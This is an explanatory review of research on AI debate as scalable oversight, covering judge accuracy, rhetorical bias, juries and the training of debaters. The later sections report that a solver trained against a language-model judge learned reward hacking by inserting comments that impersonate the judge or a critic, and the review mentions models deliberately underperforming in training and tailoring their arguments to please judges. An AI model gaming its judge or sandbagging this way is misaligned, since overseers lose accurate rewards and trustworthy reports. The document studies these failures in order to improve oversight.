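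*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks and used language models as judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the debater and the consultant, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three reading tasks, the judge could not see the article. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

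When debaters were assigned answers, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. The results were more mixed when debate was compared with a judge answering alone. On the reading tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. On the text questions without an article, it helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, which knew nothing it didn't. Consistent with this, Elasky and colleagues (2026) later found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

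Kenton and colleagues then tested models arguing for the answer they would have given anyway. A lone consultant was about as convincing when its answer was wrong as when it was right, so rewarding it for convincing the judge would reinforce its mistakes. In a debate, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong answer, though somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

The better arrangement depends on its purpose. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate overall with a consultant that argued for its own answer than with a debate, probably because Gemini was usually right when it had the article. Someone who only wants an answer might therefore do well to trust a mostly reliable model, but a developer who wants to correct the model's remaining errors needs a judge who notices them.

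For this comparison, the researchers reused transcripts from the assigned debates, selecting those in which a model's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. The comparison shows what happens when a model defends its own answer, but not whether it argues differently when it knows it is free to choose. The opponent still had to defend the other answer, even if the first model was right. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose, and a training run in 2026 used a critic with no assigned answer.

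### Why beating a consultant proves little

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues write that if debate beats randomly assigned consultancy, this shows that hearing both sides is better than "hearing only the wrong side 50% of the time". This is part of their case for scoring something like truth advantage instead of the judge's accuracy.

Suppose a judge working alone picks the right one of two answers 70% of the time. A consultant persuades her 80% of the time, whether its answer is right or wrong. After a debate, she still picks the right answer 70% of the time. In the first row of the table, a model "wins" if its answer matches the one the judge reached alone.

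| Arrangement | Judge's accuracy | Model wins when right | Model wins when wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Consultant with a randomly assigned answer | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Consultant that picks its answer and is right 90% of the time | 74% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Debate with assigned answers | 70% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

Debate looks 20 points better than the first consultant, even though debate has not helped the judge at all. It looks four points worse than the second consultant, which would do just as well by lying. The judge's accuracy rose from 50% with the first consultant to 74% with the second only because the second was usually right before anyone supervised it.

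The objection to accuracy as a measure is strongest when models choose their answers. If a coin toss assigns the answers, accuracy and truth advantage rise and fall together, because the advantage is twice the accuracy, minus 100 points. Ranking consultancy and debate by accuracy is then correct, but higher accuracy with debate than with consultancy does not prove that debate helps.

Even then, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' logarithmic measure can distinguish between two consultancies that accuracy cannot. Suppose one judge gives the consultant's answer a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, while another gives 0.5 and 0.1. Both judges put an average of 70% on the truth, but the logarithmic difference is about 0.59 for the first and 1.61 for the second. This is because the first judge's confidence in the answer is 1.8 times as high when it is right as when it is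 wrong, while the second's is five times as high. Whether this ratio matters more than the simple gap depends on how a developer turns the judge's confidence into a reward.

Their own experiment used a squared-error version that runs from −2 to 2, where zero means that a model gains nothing by arguing for the truth. GPT-4o mini judged arguments from stronger models, some of which had a calculator, on 100 school maths problems. The four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and the four versions of consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. The judge alone scored 1.24, so debate was less than 0.2 better than no help, although it was more than a point better than consultancy.

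A single argument that the judge could not question scored 1.23, far above consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that asking questions left this judge open to manipulation. They also told consultants, but not the models that gave a single argument, that it didn't matter whether their answers or arguments were correct, which may have contributed to the difference.

### Arguing for what the model believes

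A model that defends a false answer may believe it. If so, the model isn't lying, and it might argue as well as an opponent defending the true answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured models' beliefs before the debates.

Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should continue with a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers counted each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145 with stable answers. They admit that this stability is a fairly weak test of belief, and that researchers don't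 agree on a better one.

Next the researchers told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, and asked which side it would like to defend. When the judge was not described, the models rarely chose a side they disagreed with. They switched sides much more often when the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with them, such as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. Claude and Gemini switched more when they would be arguing alone, while the two OpenAI models switched more when they would face an opponent.

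A model told to persuade has reason to switch sides, so switching doesn't show that it had no real view. But letting a model choose its side to bring out its honest opinion has the weakness that Rusk and Razzak suspected in ethics bowls, because the debater can pick whatever the judge will like. Even if nobody describes the judge, a model in training could learn the judge's preferences from which answers win.

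The models then debated each other in three turns of about 200 words each. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model instructed to be objective rather than play a character. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own view. As consultants, they also won more often with a side they believed in, whether they had chosen it or been assigned it. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

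Another possible explanation is that debaters who argued for their own beliefs were usually arguing for the judge's as well. When both debaters spoke at once, an average of 84.5% of the verdicts on a question went to the same side, whichever models were arguing, so the judge's own opinion evidently counted for a lot. The judge was trained in much the same way as the debaters, and it probably shares their view on questions such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications she doesn't have. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure the judge's opinions first and pick questions on which it disagrees with the debaters.

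GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it, without knowing which was which. It more often rated the argument against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, at least in people. A simpler possibility is that the less obvious side of a question needs more explanation. Either way, a developer who rewarded arguments only for clarity and evidence could end up favouring the ones that a model doesn't believe.

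The order of speaking also mattered. In some debates, the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, and also had the last word. The second speaker won significantly more than half of these debates in five of the six pairings of models. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found a significant difference in judge accuracy between turn-based and simultaneous debates, but average accuracy doesn't measure the advantage of speaking second. If the right side wins 80% of the time when it speaks second and 60% when it speaks first, the judge is right 70% of the time on average, but the order decides one verdict in five. A training reward based on those verdicts would partly reward speaking last.

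### How far the human evidence applies to models

School debaters want to win whichever side they draw. A language model trained to be honest may not defend a falsehood as well as it could, and GPT-4's failure as a dishonest consultant may be an example. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* notes that simple debate assumes both debaters argue in earnest. A more capable model might hold back on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce a winning argument. One safety case for debate calls this exploration hacking.

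Newer models still have this problem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned true and false claims about little-known technologies to two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They had to tell the debaters to keep to a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% before reading a debate to 58% afterwards, but did not improve after a consultancy. If the copy defending the false claim argued less well than it could have, these figures overstate how much debate helps. A harder test would use a model trained to win from either side.

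The comparison between AI and human debaters is least secure for self-persuasion. Most of the shift in tournament debaters' beliefs was still present the next day, but a model's weights don't change when it argues, so it starts a new conversation unaffected by the debate. Any shift would have to come from text it can still read in the same conversation, or from training on the debates.

The closest evidence concerns models that were the target of persuasion. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 72.7% of cases after persuasion based on information and in 65.7% after appeals to empathy. Its stated beliefs and its behaviour did not always change together. These results show that a conversation can change what a model says it believes, but not that arguing an assigned side does so.

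The tournament experiment would be easy to repeat with models, adding a second group that only reads the finished arguments. If the models that wrote the arguments changed their opinions no more than the models that read them, the cause would be the text in their context rather than the act of arguing. Asking models the same questions in a new conversation, after training them on thousands of assigned debates, would show whether the training had built the effect into their weights.

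## How judges of AI debates go wrong

A debater's reward depends on the judge, who may prefer an argument because it is long or sounds expert. The debater arguing for the true answer can still win most debates if such preferences are weak or vary at random from one judge to the next, but debaters can learn to exploit preferences that are strong and predictable.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

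*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how far rhetoric sways human judges, using four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often thought guilty. The judges, who had not read the story, read six speeches in which each model presented facts that helped its side, made its accusation and then replied to the other. Both models had to stick to the facts of the story.

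The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. One version changed where the side mentioned facts the judges had already heard, to keep the judges attached to their first impression, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Another made the speeches longer and added a supporting reason. A third used fallacies such as false dilemmas and hasty generalisations, and a fourth used technical-sounding jargon. The culprit's accuser used these methods in half of the rewritten debates and the innocent suspect's accuser used them in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of arguing for the truth.

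Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. The rhetoric moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the two sides would otherwise win equally often, the manipulative side would win about 59% of the time. Estimates for each kind of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, because far fewer people saw each kind. The study is evidence that such rhetoric works in general, but not that jargon or fallacies in particular do. Length is the least clear case of manipulation, since a judge could reasonably give some weight to an extra reason.

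The order of speaking also seemed to matter. Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The table shows this alongside the effect of the rhetoric.

| Speaker | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Wins when it uses the rhetoric | Wins when its opponent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63% | 59% | 67% | 50% |
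| Second | 41% | 37% | 50% | 33% |

Being right added only about 4 points, whether a debater spoke first or second. Having the rhetoric on the debater's own side instead of the opponent's added about 17, and speaking first added about 22. The stories partly explain why being right helped so little. Their writers had designed them as puzzles, and the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom the most readers had wrongly thought guilty.

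The figure for the effect of speaking first is the least reliable. The same side spoke first in every version of a story, and the culprit's accuser went first in only two of the four stories. If the case against the culprit was easier to follow in those two, judges would have done better on them regardless of who spoke first. Swapping the order within each story would have separated the effect of order from the effect of the story. Claude 3.5 Haiku had usually favoured the second speaker when judging debates about moral dilemmas, so people may favour the first speaker and models the second.

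The 8.6-point shift also comes from rhetoric selected for its effect on model judges. Six language models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulative side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. Unscreened rhetoric might move people less, although a debater with access to a model judge could screen its own speeches in the same way.

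A more serious limit is that the opponent never saw the rhetoric. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal answered an earlier, plainer argument. An opponent's job is to expose such rhetoric, for example by naming the option that a false dilemma leaves out. They conclude that presentation can sway judges even when the other side has an opportunity to respond, but they tested only its effect when nobody exposes it.

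There is some evidence that exposure would help. After giving their verdicts, 88 judges correctly identified which side had used the rhetoric. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. However, judges who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who stressed factors such as motive or opportunity. Attending to physical evidence may help, or it may just have been decisive in the easier stories. The researchers suggest giving judges a checklist on evidence, logic and replies to objections, an idea borrowed from proposals for courts, but they have not tested one.

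### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges of public controversies usually have long-standing views on them, unlike readers judging a debate about a short detective story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States for their views on COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. Two copies of GPT-4o debated claims that researchers had already checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The judges could question the debaters, and gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. In the consultancies, where a single AI argued for one answer, that answer was right about half the time.

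| Judges' view of COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the consensus | 64%, 71% | 63%, 56% |
| Sceptical | 62%, 69% | 59%, 64% |

Debate improved both judges who accepted the consensus and those who were sceptical of it by about 7 points. The paper describes the benefit as greater for those who accepted the consensus because it compares debate with consultancy, which made that group worse. Among the sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

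A lone consultant often persuaded judges to change their answers, even when it was wrong. Judges switched 75% of the time when it argued correctly against their wrong answer, and 51% of the time when it argued falsely against their right one. An opponent seems to protect against false arguments. Among judges who accepted the consensus, 23% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates.

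The judges were still overconfident. Under the squared-error rule, their average penalty was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. They were right 70% of the time after debates, so they would have had a lower penalty there, 0.21, if they had reported 70% confidence in every verdict instead of varying their confidence.

Prior beliefs also mattered in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues. Its human judges became more accurate about little-known technologies after a debate but not after a consultancy. The 507 participants answered before reading anything, and about half began with a false general belief about the technology. For example, someone who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed might have to judge whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for them or only funded exploratory research.

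Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but this gain makes the method look better than the final score does. With two possible answers, judges who forgot their first opinion and tossed a coin would have risen to 50%. The modest final accuracy of 57.6% is a better guide to what a developer could expect. Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debates and the group discussions that followed some of them, 74% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all verdicts. A developer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone with more time or expertise.

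Language models gained less as judges. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2. It fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small model. The larger models already knew most of the answers from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief.

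In one study, some model judges were told to hold a true or a false general belief about the technology, to test whether debate would make them revise it. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it had been assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment likewise became more committed to their views after reading the same two studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 4% to 20% with a false belief. The instructions also asked the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so some of those that didn't revise may have been following the first instruction.

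Rahman and colleagues had more success with model judges. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew these details. The participants reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona reached 69.8%. The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with model judges, so their findings about people cover a single topic.

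### How debate can help and still reward rhetoric

These results are compatible because a judge's accuracy depends on how verdicts compare with the truth, while a debater's incentive depends on how the speech it gave compares with others it could have given for the same side. When both debaters are copies of one model and argue in much the same style, their rhetoric roughly cancels out and the evidence can decide the verdict.

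Suppose the right side wins 60% of debates when both sides argue plainly, and using rhetoric raises a side's win rate by 8.6 points, as it did in the detective stories. If only the wrong side uses it, the right side wins about 51%, and the truth advantage falls from 20 points to about 3. If only the right side uses it, that side wins about 69%. If both do, the right side wins 60% again. Each debater therefore gains about nine points by using rhetoric, whatever its opponent does, but a researcher who tracked only accuracy would not notice if both started using it. This assumes that the two sides' rhetoric cancels exactly, which nobody has tested in these debates. It might instead distract the judge from the evidence and make her less accurate.

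According to reviews of the transcripts by two language models, debaters in the COVID-19 experiment relied mainly on conflicting evidence and hardly ever on stories, rapport or appeals to empathy. But nobody had rewarded these debaters for winning, so this is weak evidence of how a system would argue after learning in training what judges like.

Research on persuasion without an opponent gives some idea of how judges of AI debates might go wrong. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. No opponent challenged these claims, so the study is closer to consultancy than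 to debate. An opponent would have had a reason to point out the false ones, but refuting a claim takes longer than making one. With a word limit, an opponent might answer three claims and leave a dozen unanswered. The rule that a single exposed falsehood loses the debate would help, provided the judge applied it.

### Judges who check and judges who summarise

A judge who can check the debaters' claims has less need to go by style. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this with programming problems and visual puzzles whose solutions a program can check. One model, the proposer, gave a solution and defended it. Another, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the speeches, and judged whether the solution was correct.

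In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution alone, which is harder to beat than a consultant defending a randomly assigned answer. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages their scores for recognising correct solutions and wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge and made no difference in the other two. One of the three gains shrank to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Where the critic helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. A second consultant did not have the same effect as a critic on the programming problems, so the gain did not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

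In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, for example, the judge can work through that case. A judge who treats the statement as testimony will note only that the two sides disagree about empty lists.

Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. The critics were no better than the judges at classifying solutions, and the judges checked less when a critic took part. A review of correct verdicts found that gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases with only a proposer, and in 16% to 31% with a critic as well. The critic's argument seems to have replaced the judge's own checking instead of prompting it. Because both conditions were missing in the same pairings, the experiment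 can't show whether either would be enough alone, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

In the successful pairings, the judges' scores also ended up within 3 points of the critic's scores, so the judge was about as reliable as the critic. That is a good result when the critic is trying to be accurate. These critics seldom invented faults and mostly erred by approving bad solutions. A critic that deliberately argued for rejecting good work would be a harder test.

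Later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict: judges who read only the opening statements agreed with those who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For problems like these, a developer could save money by asking for one independent critique instead. This does not refute the theory that each round narrows the dispute, because these judges could already see the entire problem and solution, and one well-aimed objection often settled the question.

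### Errors in the same direction

Some claims are too hard for any judge to check, and on some of those most people will make the same mistake. In a 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Geoffrey Irving distinguishes this from random error. If people answer a question wrongly at random 30% of the time, a debate protocol can use the majority answer from several people. Asking more people doesn't help when most of them get it wrong for the same reason, so the protocol has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

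Irving assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, say 1%, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob against it. Bob may mark up to 1% of questions as ones people get wrong, and he can replace the human answer with his own whenever the debate reaches a marked question. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument holds no matter which 1% of answers are wrong.

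This rule defeats any argument that depends on a single human judgement, because Bob will mark that question. An argument with several independent lines of support may survive. Prover-estimator debate requires a similar kind of stability. Bob could not list every question he would mark, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of him at the start and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. The developers could test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't mark too many.

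The difficulty is deciding what the 1% is a share of. If people got only one in 1,000 of the questions they ordinarily meet wrong, and most of those mistakes involved conditional probability, debaters who had learned this could steer half of their debates to a question about conditional probability. People would then be unreliable judges, even though they are reliable in general. Irving acknowledges the problem. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

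A commenter on the post worries that the rule might instead be too harsh. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions bear on any one debate, so if Bob chooses what to mark after hearing the topic, he might be able to mark every relevant question, and an honest Alice would lose. The commenter also asks how anyone could measure the share of errors on questions whose answers nobody knows. One reply suggests using larger teams of experts with more time as a benchmark. Another suggests raising Bob's allowance until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little, but acknowledges that this sets the level by what is competitive rather than by what is safe.

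### Juries

Another possible remedy is to use several judges. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial solution. Voudouris expects it to work only if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

If seven jurors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right 87% of the time. But if a shared bias leaves each juror only 30% likely to be right on some question, the majority will be right just 13% of the time. A majority vote improves accuracy only when each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. A debater arguing for the wrong answer who could steer the argument to a question where jurors share a bias would therefore have a better chance of winning before seven jurors than before one.

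*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much correlated errors weaken a panel. If the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*, the average vote of *K* judges varies as much as that of *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two. The models in the study shared most of their mistakes. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

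Carro and colleagues tried panels of both people and models. For people, they combined individual verdicts into group votes afterwards. Accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it for a simple majority, and from 46% to 65% for a vote weighted by the judges' confidence. Most of that gain came from the debate, since individual judges in the same conditions were right about 61% of the time after it. Compared with individual judges, a simple majority added one or two points and a weighted vote about four. Group discussion didn't help, as accuracy was 63% before people discussed the debate and 62% after.

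Discussion can spread an error through a panel of models. The researchers planted a true belief in some members and a false one in the rest, so that one side outnumbered the other by one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, members in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, and members of the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Whether members were outnumbered mattered more than whether they were wrong. In panels of seven copies, outvoted members who began with the true belief gave up the right answer 17% of the time, while outvoted members who began with the false belief adopted the right answer 9% of the time.

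Panels that mixed models from different companies did better. Their outvoted members gave in to the majority 11% of the time when they were right and 28% when they were wrong, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58% to 64%. This fits Voudouris's condition, but the mixed panels also had varied personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could explain the result.

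The experiment also did not test the arrangement his argument most favours, in which varied jurors vote without conferring. Only the panels of identical models voted, and since the researchers had given most members of each panel the same belief, voting tended to preserve any error in that belief. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The debaters had no information about the judges' beliefs, so they could not tailor their arguments to a bias that most of a panel shared.

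## What training AI systems to win debates produces

Most of the debaters in those experiments had not been rewarded for winning. Training rewards a model thousands of times for winning, which could make it more accurate or only more persuasive.

### Debates about a hidden story

The first encouraging result came from selecting arguments, without any training. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models defend assigned answers to questions about science fiction stories. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge.

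After debates between the most persuasive models, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges 76%, compared with 48%. Model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the added skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. When a single consultant advised the judge instead, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. However, the judge was easily led, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time.

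Arnesen and colleagues went further and changed the debater's weights. They had copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, debate each other. For each of the model's turns, they generated two speeches, continued the debate from each, and compared the judge's final confidence in the model's side. They then adjusted the weights to make the more successful speech more likely. The trained model beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and judges of debates between two copies of it were 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant in a similar way made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

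The two kinds of training also produced different habits. Training increased the number of quoted words in the debater's speeches by 96%. It reduced the number in the consultant's speeches, and 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to a different judge, the debaters' win rates correlated closely with those from the first judge (0.98). The consultants' win rates correlated much less (0.51), apparently because the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

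In both studies, as in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge had to rely on verified quotations from a story it could not read. A debater who wants to win has good reason to quote the story, and the right answer usually has better quotations to support it. Winning may be less closely tied to informing the judge when the judge already has all the material. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, so some of the gain may come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. Arnesen's results also suggest this, because replying to an opponent seems to have added little. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time when they read speeches for both answers by consultants who never saw each other's arguments.

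### Training a solver and a critic

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a training experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used competition mathematics problems with known answers and hid only the players' private reasoning from the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's verdicts supply the reward. Kenton also led the 2024 comparison of debate with consultancy, which did not train the debaters.

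Each debate had four steps:

1. The solver reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything the two have written and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes go to the solver, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.
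4. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make successful solutions and critiques more likely.

One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both solver and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model whose weights stayed frozen. The judge alone solved about 67% of the problems. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it. In this run, the researchers used the known answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained a solver without a critic, and another whose reward came from the true answers instead of the judge.

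They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right solutions and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge has then accepted 75 solutions and rejected 25, and the coefficient is

(63 × 18 − 12 × 7) / √(75 × 25 × 70 × 30) = 0.53.

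The numerator is the product of the two counts of correct verdicts minus the product of the two counts of mistakes. If the solver learns to sound more convincing without solving any more problems, the judge might accept 69 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The solver's average reward would then rise from 0.75 to 0.96, while the coefficient would fall to 0.20 and the truth advantage would fall from 50 points to about 9.

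Something similar happened to the solver that trained without a critic. The table shows results on problems the researchers kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | Reward | Judge's reliability | Solver's accuracy | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | Kept rising | Fell steadily | Rose, then fell | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | Rose less | Held steady for much longer | Rose more slowly, then levelled off | 74.7% |
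| True answers | Same as accuracy | No judge | Rose, then levelled off | 77.3% |

When trained without a critic, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and she types from the top. By lunch she has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver counted the 128 possible sets of earlier letters still on the pile and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. The right answer is 704, because she may already have typed letter 9 or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The solver added that "Bob can't find flaws", referring to the absent critic, and the judge accepted the solution.

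The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the solver trained, although nobody had changed the judge. With a critic present, the solver still took shortcuts but did not develop the same tricks. In one debate, the solver claimed a minimum value for an expression, the critic objected that no permitted numbers could produce that value, and the judge ruled against the solver.

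### Why stability matters more than two points

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers, but that was a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider this gain less important than the fact that accuracy stayed near its peak.

The solver without a critic reached 72.6% only at its peak during training, which the researchers could identify because they had the answers. On a task with no answer key, a developer would see only the reward, which kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. A developer who trained until the reward stopped improving would therefore get a worse solver than one who stopped earlier. Comparing the two solvers at their peaks makes training without debate look better than it would be in practice on such a task.

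The size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers ran training three times without a critic, four times with one and once with true answers. They calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training also changed the model more gradually, because the learning rate was a quarter as large and only half of each batch was used to train the solver. This may partly explain why the judge took longer to become less reliable.

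Another result suggests why persuasion is a constant danger in this kind of training. When the researchers used only a fifth of the problems for training, the solver trained on true answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller for the solver trained on the judge's verdicts. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A trick that persuades the judge on a few problems may therefore carry over to the rest faster than mathematical ability does.

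### Keeping the critic from winning everything

Debate training failed at first because the critic won on almost every problem. Its critiques grew much longer, exploiting the judge's preference for length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that shares the paper's title, say that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these early runs. A solver learns little if it loses almost every debate whether or not its answer is right. If it wins 2% of debates when it is right and 1% when it is wrong, a correct answer raises its chance of winning by only one percentage point, which random variation in the judge's votes can easily hide.

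The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words on critiques and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit private reasoning. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Khan and colleagues had limited debaters to 150 words per argument because their model judges also favoured longer arguments.

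Some errors can't be explained within the 150-word limit. Even with the limit, the critic still has another advantage, because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to guard against an attack it hasn't seen.

Instructions did less than the limits to restrain the critic. One prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" with a duty to the truth and told it to confirm correct solutions. The other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution was right. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, whichever prompt it had. The reward encouraged this, because the critic earned nothing when all eight votes were to accept a correct solution. It learned to point out steps that the solver had really skipped, and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex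 numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a vote or two, but seldom a majority.

The reward could also override instructions to give wrong answers. When the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, it did so at first, sometimes clumsily, as when one solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it went back to solving the problems and reached about its usual peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

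They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. This made it unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been in debates before the normal judge. The reply had not helped with the normal judge, probably because that judge was already reliable enough.

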